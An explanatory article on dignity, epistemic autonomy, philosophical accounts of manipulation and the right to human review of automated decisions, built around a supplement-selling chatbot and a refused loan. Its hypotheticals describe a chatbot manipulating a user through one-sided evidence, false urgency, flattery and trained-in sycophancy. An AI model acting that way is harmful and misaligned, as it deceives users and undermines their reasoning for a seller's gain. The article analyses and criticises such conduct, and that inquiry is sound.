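# Human dignity and epistemic autonomy as limits on AI: manipulation, degrading treatment and the right to human review

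## What dignity, epistemic autonomy and human oversight mean

Philosophers, lawmakers and AI developers appeal to human dignity and epistemic autonomy to argue that AI systems must not do certain things to people, however useful the systems may be. Human dignity is the equal worth of every person, and it rules out treating anyone merely as an object or a means. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning, which includes well-founded trust in others. These ideas underlie two practical demands. The first is that AI systems not manipulate people, which people worry about most often with chatbots, recommender systems and targeted advertising. The second is that a human be able to check the decisions that most affect someone's life, such as those that banks, employers, welfare offices and courts now make with the help of software.

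These demands can apply to very different situations. In one case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. A scoring system compares her file with the records of past borrowers, and the bank refuses her because her score falls below its cutoff. In another, a man who sleeps badly asks a chatbot which of two supplements he should take, and he buys the one it recommends. The bank made a decision about the woman, whereas the chatbot influenced a decision the man made himself. Either person might have a complaint that appeals to dignity or autonomy.

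### Dignity and the rule against mere use

Discussions of dignity usually start with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant distinguished things, which have value only as means to something that somebody wants, from persons, who are ends in themselves and cannot be replaced by anything else. From this he derived the rule that philosophers call the formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "in every case as an end withal, never as means only".

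The word "only" matters because people use one another all the time and mostly do no wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, waiters use customers to earn tips and customers use waiters to get a meal. The same encyclopedia's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* compares a taxi driver with a horse. A traveller may use either for transport, but the driver has purposes and judgement of his own, so the traveller must deal with him on terms he could agree to, for instance by paying the agreed fare. By the same reasoning, a bank does not wrong an applicant simply by hoping to earn interest from her.

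Kant's example of using someone merely as a means is a borrower who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to. Kant argued that the lender cannot possibly assent to being treated this way. Philosophers still disagree about how to turn the example into a general test. On Christine Korsgaard's reading, roughly, I use you merely as a means if my conduct prevents you from choosing whether to contribute to my end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a possible counterexample in which lost hikers secretly follow a more experienced walker down a mountain. They prevent him from choosing whether to help them, yet it seems harsh to say they wronged him. Plenty of commercial software also uses people without their noticing, and whether this alone wrongs them depends partly on whether the hikers wronged the walker.

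A person can violate someone's dignity without using them for anything. On Kant's view, showing contempt for a person is wrong even when the contempt serves no purpose. Dignity also doesn't depend on merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the respect people earn by doing something well from the respect they are owed simply as persons. Kant thought even the most vicious people are owed the second kind. A loan applicant with a terrible repayment record therefore has as much dignity as one with a perfect record. It is disputed whether a machine's verdict on her could violate that dignity.

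### Constraints and goals

A constraint limits how anyone may pursue a goal, rather than being one more benefit to weigh alongside speed, profit or health. The distinction in this form comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Course notes from Pomona College explain it with the example of a sheriff who could do more good overall by violating an innocent person's rights. If respect for rights were a goal, the sheriff would try to maximize it, and might sacrifice the innocent person to prevent more violations elsewhere. Treating rights as what Nozick called side-constraints rules out that option from the start. Kantians reason in the same way about a surgeon who could save five patients by taking one unwilling donor's organs.

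Suppose the company behind the chatbot discovers that playing on users' fears gets more of them to take a supplement that really does improve their sleep. Someone who weighs manipulation against the health gains may well decide to go ahead, while someone who treats the ban on manipulation as a constraint will tell the company to find another way of recommending the supplement. They disagree about whether process harm, the wrong done by how someone was influenced, can be acceptable when, as here, there is no outcome harm, the damage that follows from the influence.

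Constraints need not be absolute. Kant allowed no exceptions to his, but *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) treats respect for autonomy as a stringent duty that a weightier duty can override. Even on this weaker view, saving time or money would not justify overriding it.

Software has no conscience and can hardly have duties, so it is unclear how these requirements can apply to it. Laitinen and Sahlgren compare AI systems to clocks. A clock ought to show the right time, though it has no duty to do so; the duties belong to the people who make, sell and rely on clocks. In the same sense, an AI system ought not to pursue its aim, whatever the aim is, in ways that damage human autonomy, and its designers and users have the duty to make sure it does not. "An AI must not manipulate people" is thus shorthand for a standard the system should meet and for the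 responsibility people have to ensure that it does.

### Thinking for oneself while relying on others

The man with the supplements could not run a clinical trial himself, so he asked. On the strictest conception of epistemic autonomy, he stopped thinking for himself when he did. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection on the subject quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's description of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Fricker thinks that any creature like us who lived that way would have to be paranoid, cognitively impaired or deeply incoherent. John Hardwig adds that complete self-reliance would leave such a person with crude and untested beliefs.

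Many philosophers therefore understand epistemic autonomy as relying on others well. Thomas Scanlon wrote in 1972, in a passage that Matheson and Lougheed quote, that an autonomous person may rely on someone else's judgement but must be ready to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct, and must weigh it against contrary evidence. By this standard, the man can rely on the chatbot without understanding the pharmacology, as long as he has some reason to think it is reliable on questions of this kind and takes notice if a pharmacist tells him something different.

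The subject of his question also matters. Researchers on *Epistemic Autonomy*, a project the Uehiro Oxford Institute runs with the University of Glasgow, point out that deferring to an expert about whether vaccines are safe seems much less problematic than deferring about whether individual welfare should give way to the good of the community. A chatbot can answer both kinds of question in the same conversation and tone.

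Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, offer a graded account that fits these observations. They list four typical features of an epistemically autonomous person:

- figuring things out for oneself
- trusting others with good reason
- forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive competences
- believing conscientiously

Each feature comes in degrees. Their main example is Agnes, who uses the writing software Grammarly. At nine she has minimal autonomy in using it, but as a professional editor she keeps a high degree of autonomy. They attribute the difference to her skills and her understanding of AI. (Presumably the editor can tell a good correction from a bad one and the child cannot.) They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which users still believe in their own competence while becoming dependent on the tool. They argue that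 because AI systems are opaque, users need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability.

If this is right, nobody can tell from a product alone how much autonomy its users will have. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Daniele Cavalli similarly describes autonomy in general as a scale from complete determination to self-determination, along which people move as their circumstances change.

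Autonomy comes in degrees, but it can still support a line that people must not cross, because the line can apply to what others do to a person, however autonomous that person is. The nine-year-old's dependence on the software does not necessarily mean that anyone has wronged her. Someone who designed the software to get around the editor's judgement would wrong the editor, even if she remained more autonomous than the child.

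### Agency, authenticity and kinds of influence

In a wider sense, autonomy means governing one's own life as well as one's beliefs. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides this into agency and authenticity. People have agency when they can act on their beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options. They have authenticity when those beliefs and values are their own rather than the result of manipulation or another distorting influence.

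Prunkl introduced the distinction because policy documents use "autonomy" for different problems. Measures against deceptive political targeting, for example, do nothing for a passenger who cannot take control of a driverless car. Her examples of agency problems are biased systems that keep people from health care and the gradual loss of people's ability to decide for themselves when they hand over too many decisions. She lists manipulation, deception and people's tendency to adapt their preferences to whatever a recommendation system offers as problems of authenticity. The refused loan concerns agency because the applicant has lost an option, though she still wants what she wanted before. The man choosing a supplement remains free to buy either one, but it is unclear where his preference came from, so his case concerns authenticity.

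Authenticity is difficult to observe. Prunkl draws on John Christman's view that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. She concludes that researchers cannot establish whether a system manipulates people just by watching what users do, and that they should also test whether users endorse their decisions after reflecting on them. That seems sensible, although a thorough enough manipulator could also shape how users reflect.

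Influence itself comes in several kinds, and the supplement case can illustrate all of them:

- **Rational persuasion** is influence by honest reasons and evidence that a person can weigh and reject, as when the chatbot summarises the trials of both supplements and admits that they were small.
- **Manipulation** is influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning (accounts differ on what exactly makes it so), as when the chatbot picks up the man's fear of ageing from earlier messages and plays on it.
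- **Coercion** leaves a person's reasoning alone and takes away the acceptable alternatives, as when an insurer threatens to cancel his cover unless he takes the first supplement.
- **Nudging** tilts a choice through the way it is presented without removing any option, as when a shop's page lists one supplement first.

Laitinen and Sahlgren stress that a recommendation is not in itself an attack on autonomy, and they would permit deliberate nudges that the designer could openly declare on request and that people would accept. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is harder to classify. If the man hints that he already prefers the second supplement, a sycophantic chatbot will find merits in it. He does not get honest reasons, but nobody may have set out to exploit him.

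### Oversight before a decision, review after it

A decision subject is the person a decision is about. A high-stakes decision has legal or similarly serious effects on that person, for instance on their credit, benefits, work, liberty or care. A solely automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. In decision support, the system supplies a score or a recommendation and a person decides. For example, a loan refusal is solely automated if the bank's software sends it out by itself. If a loan officer reads the software's score together with the rest of the file and then decides, the software has supported a human decision.

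In practice, the boundary between human and automated decisions can be unclear. The Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of criminal courts, where judges who see an AI risk assessment may feel pressure to conform to it. (The court also ends up judging defendants partly by how other people with similar profiles have behaved.) Even without such pressure, people tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias. A loan officer who approves every score the software produces is only formally involved in the decision.

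Human oversight means that a person checks the system's output, and can change or stop it, before a decision takes effect. Human review means that a person reconsiders the decision afterwards, usually because the decision subject asks for it. The word "reviewer" covers both roles. The officer who checks the applicant's score beforehand may have only the file that the software used. In a review, the applicant can add information, for example that the debt which lowered her score belonged to another person with the same name. But this kind of review happens only if she learns of the refusal, suspects a mistake and has the time to pursue it. Some people go further and claim a right to a human decision, which means a right to have a person make, or be able to remake, a decision about them.

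The demand for human review and the ban on manipulation both rest on the idea that a person can understand reasons and respond to them, and that others therefore owe her reasons. Kant's lender is denied both an honest reason and a chance to object. Anyone who wants to change the man's mind about supplements should give him reasons he can assess, and a bank that turns the woman down should give her reasons she can dispute.

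But the protections cover different things, and a person can have one without the other. Epistemic autonomy concerns how people come to hold their beliefs, while oversight and review concern their standing before someone with power over them. The bank might explain its refusal to the applicant fully and accurately, yet give her nobody to tell that the file is wrong. The man has no decision to appeal. Because no official can reverse a belief the way a reviewer can reverse a refusal, protection against manipulation has to come mostly before or during the conversation. Both concerns arise if the bank gives the applicant a soothing but false explanation that persuades her not to ask for a review.

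## Philosophical accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, and a chatbot's message can count as manipulative on one of them and unobjectionable on another. The man who asks a chatbot which of two supplements might help him sleep can serve to compare them. Suppose the company that runs the chatbot earns a commission on the first supplement, and consider four versions of the advice:

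- In the honest version, the chatbot summarises every trial of both supplements, admits that the trials were small, mentions the commission and explains why the first supplement looks slightly better.
- In the one-sided version, it describes two trials in which the first supplement helped and leaves out a larger trial in which it made no difference. Every sentence is true.
- In the urgent version, it warns him that the first supplement will sell out tonight, although the warehouse is full.
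- In the flattering version, it tells him that he is clearly someone who takes his health seriously, and that it can see him doing well on the first supplement.

### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on another person's decision-making. They contrast it with persuasion, which for them includes offering incentives, and with coercion, because both work in the open. If the manager of a car dealership offers her sales staff overtime pay for working late, or threatens to fire anyone who goes home, the staff understand what she is doing and decide how to respond. A manipulator interferes with how the target decides, and can do so only while the target doesn't notice or doesn't understand the influence.

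Susser and colleagues make their best case with two stories about martinis, which you love but shouldn't drink. In one, your friends keep putting excellent martinis in front of you until you give in. In the other, your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you don't drink. Susser and colleagues say that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated you, even though they led you to what you admit was the better decision. You could see what the friends with the martinis were doing and weigh it, but you would feel manipulated if you found out why the articles had appeared.

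An influence can be hidden in this sense even if people see it, as long as they misunderstand it. For example, smokers can easily guess why a graphic warning is on the packet. But if they later learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put it there to drive people from smoking to drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated. Hidden influence usually works by exploiting someone's weaknesses, though Susser and colleagues do not consider this strictly necessary. They worry more about practices that target individuals more closely. Their clearest real example is a leaked Facebook strategy document, reported in 2017, about advertising to teenagers when they felt insecure. They call the practice manipulative beyond any doubt, but note that Facebook denied engaging in it.

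The standard counterexamples are people who manipulate openly. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) takes one from Anne Barnhill, in which a father who thinks New York is dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She knows what he is doing, but cancels her trip out of guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions nagging and peer pressure, which are also fairly obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that people in such cases either cannot resist, and so are coerced, or can resist and simply act on bad reasons. This reply seems inadequate in the daughter's case. Nobody forced her to stay at home, but saying she acted on a bad reason leaves out how her father worked on her feelings to get the result he wanted.

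Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, a car salesman has not manipulated a buyer who sees through his ploy. Whether manipulation occurred would then depend on the buyer's alertness, and it would be tempting to tell the public to be more alert instead of telling salesmen to stop. The objection has less force against what Susser and colleagues call manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A regulator could condemn such a strategy without showing that it fooled any particular customer.

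### Faulty states of mind

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mind. According to a 1996 version of his theory, ideally our beliefs are true, our desires are for things we have reason to want, and our emotions fit the situation. A manipulator moves one of these "psychological levers" away from its ideal setting, for example by deceiving someone, tempting them or making them angrier than the facts warrant.

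The theory can explain the cases that are difficult for the hidden-influence account, because a person can see that someone is inflating her guilt and still end up feeling too guilty. Nagging is harder to explain, since the victim may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. Noggle answers that manipulative pressure works only when the target acts against her own better judgement, which is also a mistake.

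The sober martini drinker is the best counterexample because it is hard to find the mistake. The articles about calories were accurate and led to a better decision. The drinker was wrong about why the articles appeared, but the decision did not rest on that. Philosophers also disagree about whose standards define a mistake. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's standards, whereas Barnhill's uses the target's real interests. A salesman might sincerely believe that sleeplessness is about to kill his customers and frighten them into buying pills. He thinks their terror is appropriate, so on Noggle's account he has not manipulated them.

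Philosophers are far from agreeing on what manipulation is or on its moral status. De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a 2026 journal debate on both questions between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, whose books on the subject were published within months of each other.

### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. More exactly, a person aims to manipulate someone if and only if two things hold:

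- They aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the target any reasons the target has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A later chapter, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022), compares the manipulator to the bullshitter described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar wants you to believe something false, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator likewise need not want to mislead anyone. He picks his method because it works, and if it also shows people good reasons, it does so only as a side effect.

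The account works best for Klenk's example of Zaire, an expert in online behavioural targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Nothing is hidden from her, and it isn't obvious that her doubts are mistaken. But the advertisers chose their method for its effect on sales, regardless of its effect on her understanding.

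The definition also covers much that seems harmless. Parents often get a small child into a coat by whatever means will work, because the child cannot yet follow the reasons. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but denies that it must be wrong. On this view, the word "manipulation" is not in itself a criticism, and we need a separate moral theory to determine which cases are permissible. The view is consistent, but it means that calling an act manipulative establishes less about whether it is wrong than most people who use the word expect.

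### Reflection and deliberation

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging with Richard Thaler, defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. His definition doesn't require secrecy, because he doubts that anyone can say how much an influencer must disclose. For example, it is unclear whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them effective.

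Sunstein's definition suits cases that differ by degree. A nutrition label engages shoppers' deliberation more than a cartoon tiger does, and a subliminal message, if such messages worked, would not engage it at all. The definition's weak point is its requirement that influence "sufficiently" engage deliberation. Sunstein thinks that hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim. But Susser and colleagues argue that if it is justified, the rescuers engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as they should have, so by Sunstein's definition they did not manipulate him. Klenk raises a different problem, that plenty of innocent influence makes no appeal to deliberation. A fire alarm, for example, gets people out of a building without prompting them to reflect.

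According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein's 2025 book on manipulation proposes a right against it and works out what that right would mean for artificial intelligence, deepfakes, nudges, social pressure and "sludge", his term for deliberately making an action harder than necessary so that people give up. Such a right needs a fairly firm boundary, which is difficult to draw from a definition on which manipulation comes in degrees.

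### The four versions compared

Here is how the four definitions seem to apply to the supplement advice, if the company picked each version because it expected sales.

| Advice | Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Noggle: induced mistake | Klenk: carelessness about reasons | Sunstein (2016): too little appeal to deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest evidence | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative if the company would have dropped honesty as soon as something else sold better | Not manipulative |
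| One-sided facts | Manipulative if he assumes the summary is complete | Manipulative if he overrates the evidence | Manipulative | Partly manipulative |
| False urgency | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Warm flattery | Manipulative unless he sees what it is for | Manipulative if it gives him unearned confidence | Manipulative | Largely manipulative |

Everyone condemns the false urgency, which gives the man a false belief and makes him less likely to check it by hurrying him. Presenting one-sided facts is also wrong on every account, but for different reasons, which suggest different remedies. If the problem is that the selection is hidden, the company could fix it with a notice saying that it earns a commission and shows only favourable trials. On Noggle's view, the notice helps only if it corrects the man's estimate of the evidence. On Klenk's view, it may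 change nothing, because the company still doesn't care whether he understands.

The accounts disagree more sharply about the flattery. Many people recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. If the man does, Susser and colleagues would have to say that the company has not manipulated him, while Noggle lists flattery among the ordinary forms of manipulation. The wording alone is not enough to settle whether he has been manipulated. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) observe in *Situating Vulnerability* that the same warm sentence may console one user, entrap a second and strengthen a delusion in a third, and they attribute the harm to how a relationship develops over many exchanges. A compliment to a man comparing prices is probably harmless, but if over months he has come to confide only in the chatbot, the same compliment could make it very hard for him to say no.

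Klenk's account gives the oddest verdict on the honest version. Suppose the company tested all four versions and kept the honest one only because it sold best. It disregarded whether the advice revealed reasons, so on a strict reading it aimed to manipulate its customers by telling them the whole truth. One can accept this as a point about the company's character, but the man received the evidence he needed and could weigh it, so it is difficult to see what he could complain about. For judging a product from the user's side, it is more useful to ask what the method does to users. Klenk's condition is more useful for predicting what the company will do if honesty becomes less profitable.

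### Manipulation without intent

So far the company has chosen the tactics. Suppose instead that the developers trained the chatbot to produce replies that end in a purchase, and flattery turned out to work. Nobody at the company wrote the flattering sentence or has read the conversations. In practice, sycophancy can emerge from training without anybody asking for it.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires intent. They argue that people know many causes of their choices escape their notice, and that this does not make people feel their choices belong to someone else, but that people do not expect deliberate meddling. On this view, the chatbot has not manipulated the man unless somebody meant to conceal the influence from him. But the training process selected the sentence for its effect on buyers like him, which is much closer to meddling than the effect of the weather on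 his mood.

Noggle's 1996 theory also has trouble here, since it depends on what the influencer regards as true or appropriate, and it is unclear whether a chatbot regards anything that way. His newer definition, taken by itself, concerns how an influence operates, and software could presumably introduce a mistake. Sunstein's 2016 definition does not mention intention. Klenk's definition requires an aim but no ill will, and Klenk allows that software might count as an agent in a relevant sense. A system trained on sales has at least something like an aim, and if nothing in its training rewarded giving users reasons, it meets Klenk's second condition by default.

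Klenk also suggests starting from the person influenced. In the 2022 chapter he argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused the injustice. His example is Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife is unfaithful. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's belief would be just as manipulated. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would be false and tragic but not manipulated. On this account, technology can manipulate people without having any intentions, but we need to know what people are owed before we can say whether they were manipulated. In the supplement case, we would have to decide whether a man who consults a product offered as an adviser is entitled to advice that follows the evidence.

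Other philosophers take a middle position on whether machines can manipulate people. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt treat the manipulation produced by engagement-maximising systems as emergent, more like collective action than one person's scheme. In another chapter, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us, even if they literally cannot. Barnhill doubts that the question deserves so much effort. She would rather ask what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative, and whether that worry is justified.

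Barnhill's advice suits the supplement case, because the answer about the chatbot matters less than it first appears. A standard can apply to a product while the duties fall on people, as with Laitinen and Sahlgren's clocks. If the company learns that its chatbot sells by flattery and leaves it running, the company is at least careless in Klenk's sense. Intent matters more for blame, for instance in distinguishing a negligent company from one that set out to exploit its users.

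### True beliefs and better choices

Suppose the man bought the first supplement because of the false deadline, but it really is better and he sleeps well. He has suffered no outcome harm, but many people would still say that the company wronged him. The idea of process harm is meant to explain why.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that online manipulation can cause economic losses, but that its deeper harm is the challenge to people's autonomy. In *Online Manipulation* they say that a person can be manipulated into doing exactly what she would have done anyway. They borrow an argument from Thomas Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even though a decorator might do it better, both because he wanted the result to reflect his own taste and because it mattered to him to do the choosing. Klenk makes a parallel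 point about belief. Even if Othello's wife had been unfaithful, and his belief therefore true, he could still complain about how Iago had brought him to it.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. The Kantian reason is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of the person whose life is at stake with those of outsiders who probably know less about that life. The Kantian reason applies in full to the man who sleeps well. The welfarist reason does not apply to him directly, because the outsiders happened to be right, but it can still support a general rule, since a company that sells by false deadlines will not be right about everyone.

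Someone who cares only about welfare can oppose manipulation as a policy but not object when a particular instance happens to benefit the customer. Accepting process harm means accepting that this customer still has a complaint, though it may be a small one. Susser and colleagues accept process harm, but they do not make the ban on manipulation absolute. They agree with Sunstein that manipulating a kidnapper might be justified, and add that it would remain a real harm which the benefits have to outweigh. Process harm in this sense counts against manipulation without ruling it out, so it is weaker than the constraint discussed earlier.

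### Objections to the appeal to epistemic autonomy

The most serious objection is that deferring to a reliable source is rational. If the chatbot is right about supplements far more often than the man is, he will form more true beliefs by deferring to it, and insisting on his epistemic autonomy seems likely to lead him to make more mistakes.

Epistemic autonomy includes well-founded trust, which has to respond to how reliable the source is. When a sales chatbot uses flattery or false deadlines, it breaks this connection between trust and reliability. The customer buys because he feels appreciated or hurried, and he would have felt the same if the product were worthless. Even if the chatbot is reliable, he did not buy for that reason, so he cannot defend his purchase by pointing to its reliability.

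It is also hard in practice to know when to defer to an AI system. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines systems that support decisions in fields such as medicine and finance. A radiologist who sees a patient fail to hold their breath during a scan knows that the image will be inaccurate. AI systems mostly give no such warning, so their users rely on general claims about accuracy and trust particular outputs too much or too little. Buijsman and colleagues recommend building in warnings, for instance by alerting a doctor when a case looks unlike the system's training data. This accepts much of the objection, since people could still rely on the system until a warning told them to stop.

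Financial professionals who relied on decision-support systems reported that, over time, they knew less about their customers and became less able to do the work unaided. Some of these losses don't matter much. A programmer who can no longer write certain code alone may produce better code with an assistant, and few people regret losing their skill at mental arithmetic. Losing the ability to judge whether the machine is right is more serious, because the case for deferring to it depends on the user being able to notice when deferring is no longer justified.

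Values raise a harder problem. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. They cite evidence that people can absorb a system's slant without noticing and keep it afterwards, and they argue that such shifts could accumulate until people judge by values they would once have rejected. This may be harder to repair than a lost skill, which can be practised again, because the person may see nothing to repair. The long-term part of the argument is a conjecture based on short experiments, but it shows a limit of the argument from reliability. The man can find out how often a chatbot is right about sleep, but there is no comparable record of how often it is right about how much health should matter to him. The accounts of manipulation do not help much either, because most were designed for single acts of influence,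 and a slow drift may include no act that anyone would call manipulative.

Another objection is that deliberately choosing a frame cannot be manipulation, because all communication has to select and frame information. A surgeon has to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and if she gives both figures, one must come first. Patients are reportedly more likely to agree when they hear about survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a crowded subway car, in which passengers inevitably bump into one another. Jones takes advantage of the crush to knock a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable does not excuse Jones for doing it deliberately.

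The story shows that "inevitable" doesn't imply "permissible", but it doesn't settle which figure the surgeon should mention first. Klenk's account suggests that she should choose a presentation because it helps the patient understand, which probably means giving both figures. Susser and colleagues would look at whether she is relying on the patient not to notice. Both tests permit the chatbot to give a short answer that leaves out unimportant trials, but neither permits it to leave out the large trial because mentioning it would lose the sale.

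A last objection is that people believe false and dangerous things, honest evidence often fails to change their minds, and a chatbot that refuses to steer them by other means leaves them in error. Epistemic paternalism is the practice of interfering with how people form their beliefs, without their agreement, to make those beliefs more accurate. Its defenders can fairly ask why it would be so bad to use a little flattery to lead people to the truth.

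Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes a relevant case, though he uses it for a different argument. Claire grew up in a racist environment and believes in white superiority. She has learned that science does not support this belief, and she wants to give it up. AI can make this harder in three ways. A propagandist can use it to target her. Recommendation systems can surround her with people who share the belief, without anyone intending it. A system can also keep showing her correlations between skin colour and success without information about their causes. In all three cases Claire remains free to change her mind, but keeping the old belief takes less effort than revising it.

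If the obstacle is effort, reducing it can help Claire. Coeckelbergh recommends education and access to more varied kinds of knowledge, including moral arguments against racism. A chatbot could do some of this openly, without steering her, by explaining the causes behind a correlation or telling her that a source she trusts has misled her. For Coeckelbergh, respect for epistemic agency requires only that people be able to question particular beliefs when they want to, not that they doubt everything they believe.

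His reply works best for Claire because she already wants to change. It works less well for someone who is content with a false belief, and paternalists have a stronger case there. Against them, Coeckelbergh points out that a few organisations already have far more power than others to define what people accept as true. Allowing systems to steer users towards the truth would in practice allow those organisations to steer users towards whatever the organisations believed, and users could hardly correct an influence designed to escape their scrutiny. That is a good reason to keep the rule strict for systems that talk to millions of people, but the rule still has drawbacks. If the man has decided on a harmful dose and the evidence doesn't change his mind, an invented scare story might have stopped him, and a chatbot that gives only honest reasons may not.

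## Philosophical arguments that treatment by machines can degrade people

A woman whose bank refuses her a loan could feel that it treated her as less than a person, even if it did not manipulate her and truthfully told her that its software scored her below the cutoff. A refusal is not in itself an insult, so if this one degraded her, the reason must lie in how the bank reached it.

Critics of automated decisions give at least four reasons:

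- The software reduced her to a data point.
- It could not recognise her as a person or answer to her.
- It could never be in her place.
- Handing her case to a machine expressed contempt for her.

Some of these objections are to the machine, and others are to bad procedure. We can tell them apart by imagining that the bank keeps the same machine but improves everything else. It corrects its data, explains its refusals, lets applicants add missing facts and have the software score them again, and accepts responsibility for mistakes. Any objection that still applies is an objection to letting a machine decide at all.

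### The object formula in German law

German constitutional law has the most developed legal version of the idea that people with power can degrade those they have power over. Its "object formula" forbids the state from treating a human being as a mere object. The jurist Günter Dürig developed it from Kant's formula of humanity in the mid-twentieth century, according to *Objektformel* (Bratiloveanu, 2014). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Grundlagenwerke des Verfassungsrechts* describes it as the Federal Constitutional Court's main approach to dignity.

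The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* concerned a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The Court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people on board would violate their dignity. It reasoned that nobody can lose their dignity, but that the state can deny people the respect their dignity requires by treating them in a way that calls into question their "quality as a conscious subject". The passengers and crew would be trapped and unable to influence what happened to them, and the state would kill them as a means of saving others.

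The Court rejected several defences of the law. It called the idea that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that they were doomed anyway, because dignity does not depend on how long someone has left to live, and officials on the ground could rarely be certain. The state has a duty to protect the people below, but only by means that the constitution allows. This makes dignity a constraint in Nozick's sense. If only the attackers were on board, however, shooting down the plane would not treat them as objects, because it would hold them responsible for their choices and they could avert it at any time by giving up their plan.

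The formula concerns what the state does to people and whether it still treats them as having a say in their own lives. It is not a rule about machines, since the order to shoot would have come from a government minister. The Court also said that whether treatment violates human dignity depends on the particular situation, so lawyers cannot get the answer for a new technology from the formula alone. And because a private bank is not the state, the formula can only be a guide to what might be wrong with the refused loan.

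### Reduction to a data point

Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that automation changes the nature of a decision by shifting it towards whatever people can measure. A database records what someone did but usually not why. An applicant's file might show three missed payments but not that she was in hospital at the time.

She could also complain that the bank judged her by what other people had done. The defendant in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal case, made the same complaint about COMPAS, which estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. He objected that it relied on statistics about others and not on data about him. The state's supreme court let judges use the tool because it gave them "more complete information". But the court also held, as Woods notes in *Robophobia*, that the score must not be the deciding factor in whether an offender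 can safely stay in the community, because defendants are entitled to an individual sentence.

Judging people partly by how others have behaved seems unavoidable. Nobody can observe whether the applicant will repay, so any prediction about her has to draw on earlier borrowers. A loan officer who distrusts people who often change jobs also draws on earlier borrowers, but from memory, with fewer cases and no record of them. The missing details are a better ground for complaint, but the improved bank would let her add the hospital stay. If its software could not take the stay into account, the bank would need better software or an employee who could step in.

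Some files are objectionable even when they are accurate. In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969*, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a woman fined 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory government survey. The dispute was over the survey's questions about holiday travel. The Court said the state would violate human dignity if it registered and catalogued someone's entire personality, even in anonymous statistics. But it allowed the holiday questions because they concerned conduct in the outside world and did not touch on intimate matters.

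By analogy, a bank is probably allowed to score an applicant's repayment record, but a bank that also scored her private messages, friendships and movements would come much closer to cataloguing her. This would wrong her even if the bank explained its scores and corrected its mistakes. It would wrong her just as much if clerks compiled the dossier by hand, as they would have done in 1969. The data-point argument therefore applies to bad procedure and to collecting too much data. Machines make both easier, but the argument does not show that a machine must not decide.

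### Recognition and answerability

Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, connects the worry about "data shadows" with the worry that machines lack human feelings such as empathy and solidarity. On this view, respecting a person involves understanding that her life can go well or badly, and scoring software does not understand this. Solove and Matsumi add that algorithms may mimic what people say but do not feel anything. They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that emotions involve "an awareness of value or importance". If Nussbaum is right, a decision-maker that feels nothing when a refusal makes someone lose her home does not fully understand what that refusal means.

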